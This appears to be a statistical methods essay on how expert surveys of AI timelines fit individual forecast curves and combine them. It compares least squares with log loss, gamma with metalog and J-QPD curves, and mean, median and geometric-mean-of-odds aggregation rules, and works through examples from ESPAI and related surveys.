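Researcher E from the previous section gave 10, 15 and 50 years. A curve through the first two answers has a shape parameter of about 11.7 and reaches 90% after 21 years instead of 50. For researcher D, who gave 2, 20 and 30 years, a curve through the last two answers rises so late that it gives almost no chance of HLMI within 2 years, although D put that chance at 10%.

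### What least squares does with a poor fit

Adamczewski compared the ESPAI gamma curves with the answers they were fitted to. The typical fit was acceptable. In the worse fits, where a gamma curve could not match all three answers, least squares tended to match two closely and fit the third poorly, instead of missing all three by a little. In the examples from the fixed-probabilities framing, the poorly fitted answer was always the 10% or the 90% point.

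One respondent put the chance of an event within 150 years at 90%, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. This is a difference of only about 10 percentage points, but it raises the odds from 9 to 1 to about 7,000 to 1, a factor of 777. Multiplying the odds by the same factor would raise a 50% estimate to more than 99.8%. Adamczewski informally estimated that least squares produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data.

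The pattern follows from the arithmetic of squared errors. Since no probability can exceed 100%, a curve can overshoot a 90% answer by at most 10 percentage points, which adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the sum of squared errors. Missing a 50% answer by 10 points adds the same amount, and missing it by 20 points adds four times as much. When a gamma curve can't match all three answers, the sum is often smallest if the curve fits two of them closely and misses the one nearest the end of the scale.

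This happens to researcher E. The least-squares curve passes through 10% at 10 years and 50% at 15 years, then rises to more than 99.9999% by year 50. E gave a one-in-ten chance that HLMI would take longer than 50 years, but the curve implies a chance of less than one in a million.

### Log loss

Adamczewski recommends replacing squared error with log loss, also called cross-entropy loss. If p is the respondent's probability at one of the three points and q is the curve's probability there, that point contributes

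−[p log(q) + (1 − p) log(1 − q)].

The total is the sum over the three points. Each contribution is smallest when q equals p. It grows without limit as the curve approaches 0% or 100% at a point where the respondent gave a probability in between, so missing any answer by a wide margin makes the total large.

The next table compares errors that squared error treats as equal. The last column shows how much each error raises the log loss above that of a perfect match, using natural logarithms.

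| Respondent's answer | Curve's value | Squared error | Added log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.010 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.010 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 99.98% | 0.010 | 0.53 |

Log loss penalizes turning 90% into 99.98% about 26 times as heavily as turning 50% into 60%. Adamczewski finds that gamma curves fitted with log loss avoid the extreme errors in odds. For most respondents, the two loss functions give similar curves.

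Log loss does not make the gamma curve more flexible, so some misfit remains. For researcher E, the best curve under log loss has a shape of about 2 and a scale of about 12.

| Chance of HLMI within | 10 years | 15 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher E's answers | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Gamma curve, least squares | 10% | 50% | over 99.9999% |
| Gamma curve, log loss | 20% | 36% | 92% |

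The curve now reflects E's doubts about the distant future, but it moves E's 50% year from 15 years away to 20. An analyst who only wants a 50% date could reasonably prefer least squares for a respondent like this, since it leaves the 50% answer unchanged. Log loss is the safer choice for a 10% or 90% date, or for a chart of individual curves. The argument for least squares is weaker in the fixed-years framing, because respondents may never state a 50% year.

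The theoretical case for log loss is also loose. Adamczewski motivates it by analogy with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, but presents the analogy only as an intuition. The analogy treats each of a respondent's three answers as a separate distribution over "happened" and "not happened", although they all lie on a single curve.

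Both loss functions measure errors in probability, even when respondents were asked for years, because this limits the influence of very large answers. If errors were measured in years, a respondent who answers 5, 20 and 1,000 years would get a curve determined almost entirely by the last answer, and the placeholder for "never" would outweigh every other answer.

### Other standard families

ESPAI never justified its choice of the gamma distribution, and Adamczewski knows of no strong argument for any particular family. Such an argument would have to come from the subject matter being forecast. For example, if experts thought of a quantity as the sum of many small independent contributions, an analyst might impose a normal distribution even on answers that don't quite fit it.

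The exponential distribution is the gamma distribution with its shape fixed at 1. Only its scale can vary, so on every respondent's fitted curve, the 50% year is 6.6 times as far away as the 10% year, and the 90% year is 3.3 times as far away as the 50% year.

The Weibull distribution has two parameters, like the gamma, but bends differently:

F(t) = 1 − e^(−(t/λ)^c).

A Weibull curve that passes through 10% at 5 years and 50% at 20 years reaches 90% after about 48 years, while a gamma curve through the same points takes about 53. If the respondent's own estimate for 90% was 50 years, the choice of curve hardly matters.

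The generalised gamma distribution adds a third parameter by replacing t/θ in the gamma formula with (t/θ)^c. It includes both the gamma and the Weibull as special cases. Adamczewski found in extensive trials that three parameters were not enough to match every set of three answers. There is no proof either way, and Adamczewski invites readers to send one.

Some analyses smooth all the answers together instead of fitting individual curves. Grace and colleagues in 2016 and Zhang and colleagues in 2019 both drew such a line with LOESS (locally estimated scatterplot smoothing), which fits a separate small regression around each year and assumes no particular shape for the curve. In the 2019 data, the main gamma-based curve was steeper than the LOESS line, though the 50% year varied little between methods.

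LOESS is useful as a check but awkward as a main method. In the fixed-probabilities framing, every answer is 10%, 50% or 90%. Answers for very late years are mostly 90%, so the smoothed line there tends towards 90% even if nearly all respondents are certain the milestone will have been reached by then. The line at any given year also depends on which respondents named a nearby year, so it isn't an average of what all respondents believe about that year.

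### Curves that pass through all three answers

For the 2023 data, Adamczewski prefers "flexible distributions", which use interpolation to draw a smooth curve through given points. They exactly fit three answers, or any other number of them, and can have a lower or upper bound. Because the fit is exact, the analyst doesn't need a loss function to measure misfit.

The drawback of these curves is that the method is proprietary. Adamczewski developed it and offers it through MakeDistribution, a web tool with a paid programming interface, so the recommendation favours the author's own product. Anyone can rerun the ESPAI analysis, because the fitted curves are stored with the open-source code. But an analyst with new survey data would have to use the paid service or find another family of curves.

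Adamczewski reported knowing of no three-parameter family of distributions that always fits three points. There are two published candidates, both quantile-parameterised distributions, which analysts define directly by points on the curve.

One is the metalog, introduced by Keelin (2016) as a flexible system whose curves need no search by trial and error. Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, give the version with three terms. It runs in the opposite direction from the gamma formula, from a probability y to a number of years:

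M(y) = a₁ + a₂ ln(y/(1−y)) + a₃ (y − 0.5) ln(y/(1−y)).

Three answers give three equations, which determine a₁, a₂ and a₃ exactly. The analyst uses the logarithms of the years to rule out dates before the survey.

The metalog formula gives a probability curve only if the year keeps rising as the probability rises, and for some answers it doesn't. With answers at 10%, 50% and 90%, the formula works if the 50% year lies between about one sixth and five sixths of the way from the 10% year to the 90% year on a log scale. Researcher E's 50% year is a quarter of the way along, so the curve matches all three of E's answers. Researcher D's is 85% of the way along, so the formula fails, and the year gets earlier as the probability rises from about 85% to 97%. Rongen and colleagues fix such failures by adding a lower or upper bound.

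Adamczewski must have known about the metalog, since Rongen and colleagues credit Adamczewski's software for their metalog calculations. The metalog family doesn't contradict the claim, because it doesn't always fit.

The other candidate, the J-QPD, comes closer. Hadlock and Bickel (2017) created it in *Johnson Quantile-Parameterized Distributions* by extending an older family of curves. Given the bounds, the J-QPD matches any three answers at symmetric probabilities, such as 10%, 50% and 90%. Like Adamczewski, Hadlock and Bickel complained that ordinary curve fitting often misses the points the expert gave.

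With its lower bound set at zero, the J-QPD is the kind of family Adamczewski was looking for, but only for the fixed-probabilities half of ESPAI. It requires probabilities that are symmetric around 50%, and in the fixed-years framing someone may answer 10%, 30% and 60%. The claim therefore still holds for a family that has to fit answers from both framings.

### A survey that dropped the gamma curve

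Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, used quantile-parameterised curves in a survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults. They asked when an AI system with subjective experience would exist, using both framings. They had planned to fit gamma curves but abandoned the plan because a gamma curve has two parameters and typically cannot reproduce three answers.

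They tried up to four families of curves for each person, in a fixed order, and kept the first one that passed a test. For most families, the curve had to come within one year of each answer, but the skew-normal mixture had to come within one percentage point.

| Family, in the order tried | People fitted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Metalog, with a lower bound of zero | 812 | 66.4% |
| J-QPD, fixed-probabilities framing only | 18 | 1.5% |
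| Mixture of three skew-normal curves | 90 | 7.4% |
| Shifted log-normal | 194 | 15.9% |
| None | 109 | 8.9% |

Every analysis that used curves excluded the people in the bottom row. A gamma fit excludes no one, since least squares always returns a curve, even if it fits badly. Strict matching therefore avoids bad fits but can bias the results, because people whose answers are hard to fit may hold different views from the rest.

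The results show signs of this. Among AI researchers in the fixed-years framing, the raw probabilities for 2034 averaged 34.0%, but the fitted curves averaged 35.9%. For the public, the figures were 36.2% and 39.0%. The accepted curves stay close to the respondents' answers, so most of the difference probably comes from leaving out people whose answers were incoherent or could not be fitted with a curve. Those people must have given lower probabilities on average.

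Answers of 0% are a likely cause. The metalog formula can't use answers of 0% or 100% as they stand, because its logarithm is infinite at those values. This would happen often with ESPAI data, since many respondents in the fixed-years framing answered 0%. Replacing 0% with a small number such as 0.1% makes the formula work, but the analyst has to choose that number, and the choice affects the shape of the curve.

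### The combined curve hardly moves

The choice of curve makes very little difference to the published dates. Adamczewski recalculated the combined 2023 curves with log loss instead of squared error, and they hardly changed. Replacing the gamma curves with flexible ones had only slightly more effect. The Weibull and generalised gamma distributions, each tried with both loss functions, also gave almost the same result. None of the many other variations Adamczewski ran had a dramatic effect.

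Adamczewski admits to not fully understanding why the effect on the combined curve is so small, but tentatively suggests that most of the gamma fits were acceptable to begin with. Several of the errors leaned in one direction, but in most cases about 80% of them were close to zero.

Averaging over a large group may cancel some of the errors from bad fits, because the fits err in different directions. Researcher D's least-squares curve gives HLMI about a 3% chance within 10 years, whereas a straight line between D's answers gives 28%. Researcher E's curve gives 96% within 24 years, whereas a straight line between E's answers gives 60%.

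Given this finding, the use of a gamma curve isn't a good reason to reject the published HLMI date. The finding is less reassuring for work that uses the individual curves. Zhang and colleagues regressed each person's fitted 50% year on personal characteristics to see which went with earlier dates, and Dreksler and colleagues used fitted 50% years to compare researchers with the public. One person's misfit also doesn't cancel out in a chart of individual forecasts. For these purposes, it is worth the extra work to use a family of curves that matches the answers.

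### Dates beyond the last answer

The choice of curve matters most far from the respondent's answers. For example, a respondent who gave the median fixed-years answers for FAOL in 2023 would have put the probability at 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. Three common families of curves can match those answers to within 0.6 percentage points.

| Curve | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years | By 2116 | 50% year |
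|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 0.6% | 2% | 10% | 28% | 2165 |
| Gamma | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 26% | 2181 |
| Log-normal | 0.4% | 2% | 10% | 22% | 2252 |

These curves fit the answers equally well, but the respondent's 50% year varies by 87 years depending on which one the analyst picks. The curves' probabilities for 2116, the published FAOL date, are much closer together. This also helps to explain Adamczewski's result. ESPAI averages probabilities, so a large disagreement about one person's 50% year enters the average as a difference of a few percentage points. The combined FAOL curve is flat, though, so even a few points can shift the forecast date by several years.

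*Evaluating Methods for Modeling and Aggregating Continuous Distributions of Forecaster Belief* (Tidwell, 2017) compared modelling methods using forecasts that could be checked against events. The methods differed most in accuracy when an event happened long after the last date the forecasters had been asked about. Forecasts for such dates depend heavily on the model's assumptions, and Tidwell advises caution in treating them as the crowd's beliefs. The same caution applies to the FAOL date, to the extent that it depends on fixed-years answers.

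Tidwell also found that a closer fit need not mean a better forecast. Gamma curves matched people's judgments more closely than exponential curves did, but the exponential curves predicted events more accurately. Tidwell's explanation is overfitting: the more flexible curve reproduced quirks in the answers that had no predictive value. (The study also compared ways of combining forecasters, which is a separate matter.)

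This result complicates the case against the gamma distribution. Adamczewski objects that a curve that misses an answer distorts what the expert believes. But people answer quickly and in round numbers, and a respondent who types "50 years" might have typed 40 or 60 on another day. The curve should pass through the answers if the aim is to report what researchers said, but a less flexible curve might better predict when machines will reach a milestone. Tidwell's comparison supports that possibility, though it isn't direct evidence about curves that match every answer, and nobody can yet run the same test on HLMI forecasts.

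A fitted curve is a guess even between the answers a respondent gave. Rongen and colleagues tested such guesses on studies in which experts had given five percentiles for each quantity. They removed the 25th and 75th percentiles, fitted curves to the 5th, 50th and 95th, and checked where each curve put the missing two. They compared the metalog with a much cruder method that joins the answers with straight lines.

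Both methods predicted the missing percentiles poorly. The straight lines did better on average, and the metalog concentrated the probability more tightly than the experts had. In about 20% of cases, the experts had placed the 25th percentile exactly halfway between the 5th and the 50th, which suggests many of them were dividing up an interval rather than picturing a smooth curve. So a curve can match all three of a person's answers and look natural but still misrepresent what they would have said about the years in between.

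Rongen and colleagues conclude that asking for more points is the best way to learn more about an expert's curve, but they found that the extra percentiles hardly affected the accuracy of the combined forecasts. Across 17 studies, weighting experts by five percentiles instead of three raised the average accuracy score by only 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. For HLMI, more points would probably change little, because the published date falls between the years in the questionnaire. For FAOL, one extra question about the chance within 100 years would remove much of the need to extrapolate.

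## Combining the curves and how far each rule moves the date

After fitting, an analyst has hundreds of curves for one milestone and must merge them into one. Adamczewski rates the merging rule's effect on the combined 2023 curve as high and the effect of the curve family as minimal. The choice of rule mostly affects the early and late dates. Where analysts have tried both a mean and a median on ESPAI and the 2019 survey, the 50% years for HLMI have differed by only a few years.

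### Averaging vertically and horizontally

An analyst can combine respondents' curves vertically or horizontally on a chart with years along the bottom and probabilities up the side. Combining them vertically means picking a year, such as 2047, and combining the respondents' probabilities for that year. Combining them horizontally means picking a probability, such as 50%, and combining the years when the curves reach it. Repeating the first procedure for every year, or the second for every probability, produces a full curve.

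In the formulas below, n is the number of respondents, Fᵢ(t) is respondent i's probability that the event happens within t years, and Qᵢ(p) is the number of years until that probability reaches p. F(t) and Q(p) are the same quantities for the group.

| Rule | Formula | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | F(t) = (1/n) × Σ Fᵢ(t) | Vertical |
| Median of curves | F(t) = median of F₁(t), …, Fₙ(t) | Either |
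| Average of quantiles | Q(p) = (1/n) × Σ Qᵢ(p) | Horizontal |
| Median of parameters | F(t) = gamma curve with shape = median of kᵢ and scale = median of θᵢ | Neither |
| Geometric mean of odds | F(t) / (1 − F(t)) = [Π Fᵢ(t) / (1 − Fᵢ(t))]^(1/n) | Vertical |

ESPAI's published dates come from the mean of probabilities, which Grace and colleagues also call the "mixture" in their paper on the 2016 survey. The name fits because the combined curve is the forecast of someone who picks one respondent at random and believes that person's curve.

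Averaging quantiles has a practical advantage when forecasters supply only a few of them, because an analyst doesn't have to draw a curve for each person first. Half of ESPAI's respondents give the years for 10%, 50% and 90%. An analyst could likewise average the other half's probabilities at the three set dates without drawing curves.

The geometric mean of odds works vertically, but on a different scale. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so 50% is 1 and 90% is 9. The analyst multiplies everyone's odds for a year, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, describe a general form that covers this rule and the mean of probabilities:

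h(F(t)) = (1/n) × Σ h(Fᵢ(t)).

h is any continuous function that rises with the probability. The formula gives the mean of probabilities if h(p) = p, and the geometric mean of odds if h(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Taylor and Meng propose averaging along a sloping line, between vertical and horizontal. The analyst chooses the slope that would have scored best on past forecasts, but nobody has a record of resolved HLMI forecasts to use for this.

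### Three respondents and five rules

Suppose three respondents hold curves of the form

F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m),

where m is 10 years for the early respondent, 40 for the middle one and 200 for the late one. Each curve reaches 50% after m years, 10% after 0.152 × m years and 90% after 3.32 × m years.

| Years until the probability reaches | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early respondent | 1.5 | 10 | 33 |
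| Middle respondent | 6.1 | 40 | 133 |
| Late respondent | 30.4 | 200 | 664 |
| **Mean of probabilities** | 3.7 | 36 | 350 |
| **Median of curves** | 6.1 | 40 | 133 |
| **Average of quantiles** | 12.7 | 83 | 277 |
| **Median of parameters** | 6.1 | 40 | 133 |
| **Geometric mean of odds** | 6.3 | 34 | 90 |

The 50% column is the easiest to check.

- Mean of probabilities: after 36 years, the three respondents' probabilities are 91.8%, 46.4% and 11.7%, which average 50%.
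- Median of curves: the three curves never cross, so the middle respondent's curve is the median throughout.
- Average of quantiles: (10 + 40 + 200) / 3 is about 83.
- Median of parameters: all three curves are gamma curves with a shape of 1, and their scales are 14.4, 57.7 and 288.5. The medians, 1 and 57.7, belong to the middle respondent.
- Geometric mean of odds: after 34.3 years, the odds are 9.8, 0.81 and 0.126. They multiply to 1, and odds of 1 mean 50%.

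Four of the five rules put the 50% year between 34 and 40. Their 90% years run from 90 to 350.

### Why the mean of probabilities spreads out the dates

In the example, the mean of probabilities gives the earliest 10% year and the latest 90% year of any rule. After 3.7 years, the early, middle and late respondents' probabilities are 22.6%, 6.2% and 1.3%, so the early respondent contributes three-quarters of the combined 10%. After 350 years, the early and middle respondents are practically certain that the event has happened, but the late respondent still sees a 30% chance that it hasn't. Averaged across the three respondents, that 30% accounts for the group's remaining 10% doubt.

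The same thing happens in large groups. If a tenth of the respondents are certain that an event will happen by 2030, the mean for 2030 is at least 10%, even if everyone else says 0%. If slightly more than a tenth say 0% for 2200, the mean for 2200 is below 90%, even if everyone else is certain. The median doesn't reach 10% or 90% until at least half the respondents give a probability that high.

Disagreement between forecasters adds variance when their probabilities are averaged, as it did in LEAP's pooled forecasts. Averaging their quantiles can never give a larger variance than averaging their probabilities, because the disagreement cancels out, according to *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, a review of ways to combine forecasts.

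Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) showed in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* that the two rules also give the same mean. In the example, the mean waiting time is 120 years under both, but the standard deviation is 208 years under the mean of probabilities and 120 under the average of quantiles. The 50% year also differs, at 36 under the mean of probabilities and 83 under the average of quantiles, because the curves are so lopsided that the mean is a poor guide to the midpoint.

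*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, a 2023 paper on epidemic forecasts, describes the assumption behind each rule. An analyst who averages probabilities treats disagreement as real uncertainty about the event and keeps it in the result, while one who averages quantiles treats it as something like sampling error around a shared view and removes it.

Taylor and Meng give the example of two bell-shaped forecasts that are far apart. Averaging the probabilities gives a distribution with two humps, one for each forecaster, while averaging the quantiles gives a single hump halfway between them, where neither forecaster put much probability.

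### What one late answer does

Suppose the late respondent's 50% year is 2,000 years away instead of 200, and the other two respondents stay the same.

| Rule | 50% year before | 50% year after | 90% year before | 90% year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 36 | 44 | 350 | 3,474 |
| Median of curves | 40 | 40 | 133 | 133 |
| Average of quantiles | 83 | 683 | 277 | 2,270 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 34 | 52 | 90 | 115 |

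The mean of probabilities gives a fairly stable 50% year, but its 90% year grows almost in proportion to the late respondent's answer. The average of quantiles is unstable at every probability, for the same reason that an average of raw years is. On the ESPAI data, Adamczewski found that the median was the only workable way to combine years.

The average of quantiles also fails if a respondent's curve levels off. Someone who sees a 30% chance that HLMI never arrives has no 90% year to average. The mean of probabilities and the median of curves still work, because the curve has a probability for every year.

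### The two medians are the same

The median of curves is the only rule in the table that an analyst can apply in either direction, taking the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability. Adamczewski got the same answer both ways on the ESPAI data. Adamczewski thought this was probably a theorem, but had not looked for a proof and asked readers to send one or a counterexample.

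A short argument proves it for an odd number of respondents whose curves rise without jumps or flat stretches. For any probability, say 30%, T is the median of the years at which the respondents' curves reach it.

1. Counting the person in the middle, more than half of the respondents reach 30% at T or earlier. So more than half give a probability of at least 30% for year T.
2. Counting the same person again, more than half reach 30% at T or later. So more than half give a probability of at most 30% for year T.
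3. The median probability for year T is therefore at least 30% and at most 30%, which makes it exactly 30%.

The curve of median probabilities and the curve of median years both pass through the point (T, 30%). The argument works for any other probability too, so the two curves are identical.

With an even number of respondents, the median is the average of the two middle values, so the direction matters again. For just the early and middle respondents in the example, the horizontal median puts the 50% year at (10 + 40) / 2 = 25, while the vertical median reaches 50% after 18.6 years. In a survey with hundreds of respondents, the two middle values are usually so close that the direction makes almost no difference.

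Hora, Fransen and colleagues (2013) proved in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* that, under certain conditions, taking medians of probabilities gives the same curve as taking medians of quantiles. Taylor and Meng found that taking medians along a sloping line also gives that curve.

Analysts can use this result to check how well the individual curves fit. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the raw medians are medians of years. If the fitted curves match everyone's answers, the median of curves must pass through those raw medians, which were 5, 20 and 50 years for HLMI in 2023. In the fixed-years framing, it must pass through the raw median probabilities. If the combined curve misses these points by much, the individual curves don't fit the answers.

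### When the median of parameters goes wrong

In the three-respondent example, the median of parameters gives the same result as the median of curves because the curves differ only in scale. When the curves also differ in shape, the two rules can give very different dates.

Here are three invented researchers whose gamma curves differ in both respects.

| | Shape | Scale | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|
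| Researcher J | 0.5 | 87.9 | 20 |
| Researcher K | 2 | 59.6 | 100 |
| Researcher L | 4 | 5.4 | 20 |
| Median of parameters | 2 | 59.6 | 100 |
| Median of curves | | | 20 |

Two of the three researchers, J and L, expect an even chance after 20 years, but taking the median of each parameter gives 100 years. A curve's date depends on both its shape and its scale. J's curve has a large scale and a small shape, while L's has a small scale and a large shape, so K has the median value of both parameters even though K's date is by far the latest.

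The result also depends on which parameters the analyst uses to describe a gamma curve. Some textbooks use the shape and the mean (shape times scale) instead of the shape and the scale. The three means are about 44, 119 and 22 years. A curve with the median shape, 2, and the median of the means, 44, reaches 50% after 37 years instead of 100, even though the researchers' views haven't changed.

Real groups are larger and probably less prone to this problem, and Zhang and colleagues got plausible dates from the median of parameters. They valued it because it resists outliers and is simpler to compute than the mean of probabilities. The median of curves also resists outliers and can't go wrong in this way, so an analyst who uses the median of parameters should calculate both.

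### Why answers of 0% and 100% break the geometric mean of odds

The geometric mean of odds responds to differences that barely affect an ordinary mean. Adamczewski gives the example of two forecasters who put an event at 1% and 10%. The ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If the lower forecast falls to 0.1%, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. This sensitivity makes sense if the forecaster has good reason to distinguish one in a hundred from one in a thousand, but it is a drawback if the forecaster is overconfident.

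An answer of 0% has odds of zero, which makes the product of all the odds zero, so a single respondent can bring the group's probability down to 0%. An answer of 100% has infinite odds, so a single respondent can also push the group to 100%. If one respondent answers 0% and another answers 100%, the formula multiplies zero by infinity, which is undefined.

Adamczewski found that for almost any year, many ESPAI respondents' fitted curves are so close to 0 or 1 that software treats them as exactly 0 or 1. Rounding is part of the problem. Standard software can store a probability of 10^(−18), but it rounds 1 − 10^(−18) to exactly 1, so very high probabilities round to 1 sooner than equally extreme low ones round to 0. An analyst can avoid this by working with the logarithm of the chance that the event has not happened yet, which R's pgamma returns with lower.tail = FALSE and log.p = TRUE. That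 doesn't help with the many respondents who entered 0% or 100% themselves.

The geometric mean of odds also makes errors from the fitting step more serious. Least squares turned one respondent's 90% into 99.98%, which multiplied the odds by 777. If 15% of a group had upward errors of that size, the mean of probabilities would rise by about 1.5 percentage points. The geometric mean of odds would rise by a factor of 777^0.15, or about 2.7, enough to turn 50% into 73%.

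### Capping the extreme answers

The usual remedy is to cap the probabilities, which statisticians call winsorizing. With a cap of 1%, the analyst changes every probability below 1% to 1% and every probability above 99% to 99%. The formula then always gives an answer, but the answer depends on the cap.

Suppose eight of ten respondents put an event at 50% and two put it at 0%. The mean of probabilities is 40%.

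| Cap | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 39% |
| 1% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 20% |
| 0.01% | 14% |
| One in a million | 6% |

The respondents have not said which cap is right. Two people who type "0" may mean "under 1%" or "impossible", and the group's probability is 29% if they mean the first and zero if they mean the second. An average of years has the same problem because it depends on the placeholder chosen for "never". For this reason, Adamczewski considers the capped rule useful for exploring the data but unsuitable for a headline result.

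One such exploration was an informal comparison of the rule with the published ESPAI method, made by looking at the curves. For both HLMI and FAOL, the mean of probabilities roughly matches the geometric mean of odds with a cap of 10%, as it does in the table. Using the mean therefore has about the same effect as treating every forecast below 10% as 10% and every forecast above 90% as 90%. Adamczewski considers this extreme distrust, because half of the respondents had to name the years in which the probability would reach exactly 10% and 90%.

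### HLMI in the 2016 and 2019 surveys

Grace and colleagues combined the 2016 ESPAI answers using the mean of probabilities and reported a 10% chance of HLMI within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45. Zhang and colleagues later applied the median of parameters to the same data. The raw medians in the table come from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and cover only the half of respondents who were asked the fixed-probabilities version of the question.

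| HLMI, 2016 data | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 2025 | 2061 | |
| Median of parameters | 2032 | 2058 | 2106 |
| Raw median, fixed-probabilities framing | 2031 | 2056 | 2116 |

Switching from the mean to the median of parameters moves the 50% year three years earlier and the 10% year seven years later. For 2025, the mean gives a 10% probability of HLMI, five times the 2% from the median of parameters, so the choice of rule matters to a reader who wants to know whether HLMI is a realistic possibility within a decade. The two rules differ much less for 2060, when the mean gives just under 50% and the median of parameters gives 53%.

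Zhang and colleagues tried both rules again on the 2019 survey. The 50% years were very close, with the median of parameters giving 2060. That rule also gave a steeper curve, which rises from 10% in 2034 to 90% in 2107. Zhang and colleagues attribute the steepness partly to the gamma assumption, but this can't explain why the two rules differ, because both start from the same fitted curves. The mean of probabilities gives a flatter curve because it keeps the disagreement between respondents.

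A three-year difference between rules matters little for a single forecast, but it can reverse the apparent trend between surveys. Zhang and colleagues recalculated the 2016 survey's date with their own rule before comparing it with the 2019 survey's, and found a shift from 2058 to 2060. If they had used the published date of 2061, the forecast would have appeared to move one year earlier instead of two years later.

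### FAOL in the 2016 survey

The rules disagree far more about FAOL. For the 2016 data, Grace and colleagues reported a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122, using the mean of probabilities. AI Impacts gives the raw medians in the fixed-probabilities framing as 50 years for 10%, 90 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%. (The row above in the same table reads 50, 100 and 200, but it belongs to the question about an occupation likely to be among the last to become automatable.)

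This comparison is imperfect because the mean covers both framings and the raw medians cover only one. But framing can't explain the gap at the 10% date, because the fixed-years respondents were even more sceptical. Their median probability of FAOL was 0.01% within 20 years and 3% within 50. So the median respondent in each half of the sample gave FAOL much less than a 10% chance within 20 years. The mean reached 10% by then because a minority gave much higher probabilities.

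The two causes are harder to separate for the 50% date. Adding the fixed-years respondents makes the date later, and so does averaging in people who expect FAOL centuries from now. The published figures don't show how much of the 32-year gap between 90 and 122 comes from each.

### The gap between mean and median in 2023

Adamczewski plotted the mean of probabilities and the median of curves for six milestones in the 2023 data: HLMI, FAOL and the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. For all six, the median curve is steeper than the mean curve. It is lower in the early years, so it gives later dates, then rises above the mean and gives earlier dates from then on.

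The raw medians from 2023 show how large the early gap is for FAOL. The mean of probabilities reaches 20% in 2051. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the median respondent expected a 10% chance of FAOL by 2063. In the fixed-years framing, the median probability was 10% by 2073. At least half of each group therefore gave FAOL a chance of no more than 10% by 2051, so the median for the whole sample in that year was at most 10%, half the published 20%.

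The gap is even larger at the late end. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the median respondent expected a 90% chance of FAOL by 2123. The mean doesn't reach 80% until 2843, and would reach 90% even later. For HLMI, the same group's median 90% year was 2073, while the published curve reaches only 80% by 2110. These gaps are partly due to the fixed-years respondents, who gave later dates.

Near 50%, the two rules almost agree. Adamczewski notes that the median of curves, applied to flexible distributions, gives 50% years very similar to the published 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. (Adamczewski's own headline curve also merges the HLMI and FAOL answers, so its dates don't isolate the effect of the rule.)

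### Two clusters of opinion on FAOL

To explain the pattern, Adamczewski looked at how respondents' probabilities for a given year were distributed. For FAOL by 2040 or 2060, a large majority of the probabilities are very low and a few are high, which raises the mean far above the median. For 2080 and 2100, respondents form two large clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. By 2200, a minority of low probabilities pulls the mean below the median.

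When respondents fall into two clusters, the median can change much more than the mean. Suppose 55 of 100 respondents give a probability of 2% for some year and 45 give 98%. The mean is 45% and the median is 2%. For a year slightly further out, ten people in the low cluster also give 98%, which raises the mean to 55% and the median to 98%.

The mean rises gradually as people move from one cluster to the other, while the median stays near zero until half of them have moved and then rises sharply. Both pass 50% at about the same time, so the published FAOL date would be much the same under either rule. But "a 50% chance" describes opinion poorly at that point, because half the people in the example think FAOL will almost certainly have arrived and the other half think it almost certainly won't have.

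The pattern is milder for HLMI. The probabilities are skewed in the same directions in early and late years, but Adamczewski found no year with two strongly separated clusters.

### A survey where only the median was usable

*Forecasting Transformative AI*, the 2019 survey of people at AI conferences, can be used to compare the median of curves with an average of years. Respondents estimated when AI systems would be able to do a given share of the tasks that people are paid for. The scenarios had either many "narrow" systems sharing the work or a single "broad" system doing all of it.

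| Years until a 50% chance | Raw median | Median of curves | Average of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, narrow systems | 10 | 11.6 | 22.0 |
| 90% of tasks, narrow systems | 25 | 24.8 | 65.2 |
| 90% of tasks, one broad system | 32.5 | 33.2 | 60.6 |
| 99% of tasks, narrow systems | 50 | 50.4 | 78.1 |
| 99% of tasks, one broad system | 50 | 56.5 | 106.2 |

The median of curves stays close to the raw median, as expected when all answers come from the fixed-probabilities framing and the curves fit reasonably well. The largest difference is 6.5 years, for one broad system that does 99% of tasks. Many people may have entered exactly 50 there, and gamma curves that don't fit the answers exactly would spread out that cluster.

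The average of years is 1.5 to 2.6 times as late as the median of curves, even though the analysts treated every answer above 5,000 years as "never" and discarded it. Up to 15 of the 164 people who finished the survey gave such an answer. Leaving these answers out makes the dates in all three columns too early, but putting them back would change the medians only modestly.

### A group small and similar enough for the rule not to matter

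In January 2023, eight members of a forecasting group published individual forecasts for AGI, which they defined as a system able to pass a demanding Turing test against a well-informed human with access to experts. Samotsvety (2023) lists each member's probability for each of three years, along with the group's averages.

| Chance of AGI by | Lowest and highest | Mean of probabilities | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
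|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% to 40% | 31% | 31% | 30% |
| 2050 | 44% to 75% | 63% | 65% | 63% |
| 2100 | 67% to 93% | 81% | 80% | 82% |

The rules give results within two percentage points of each other. The forecasters had discussed the question together, their probabilities were fairly close, and nobody answered 0% or 100%. The choice of rule matters more when forecasters disagree as widely as they do in ESPAI.

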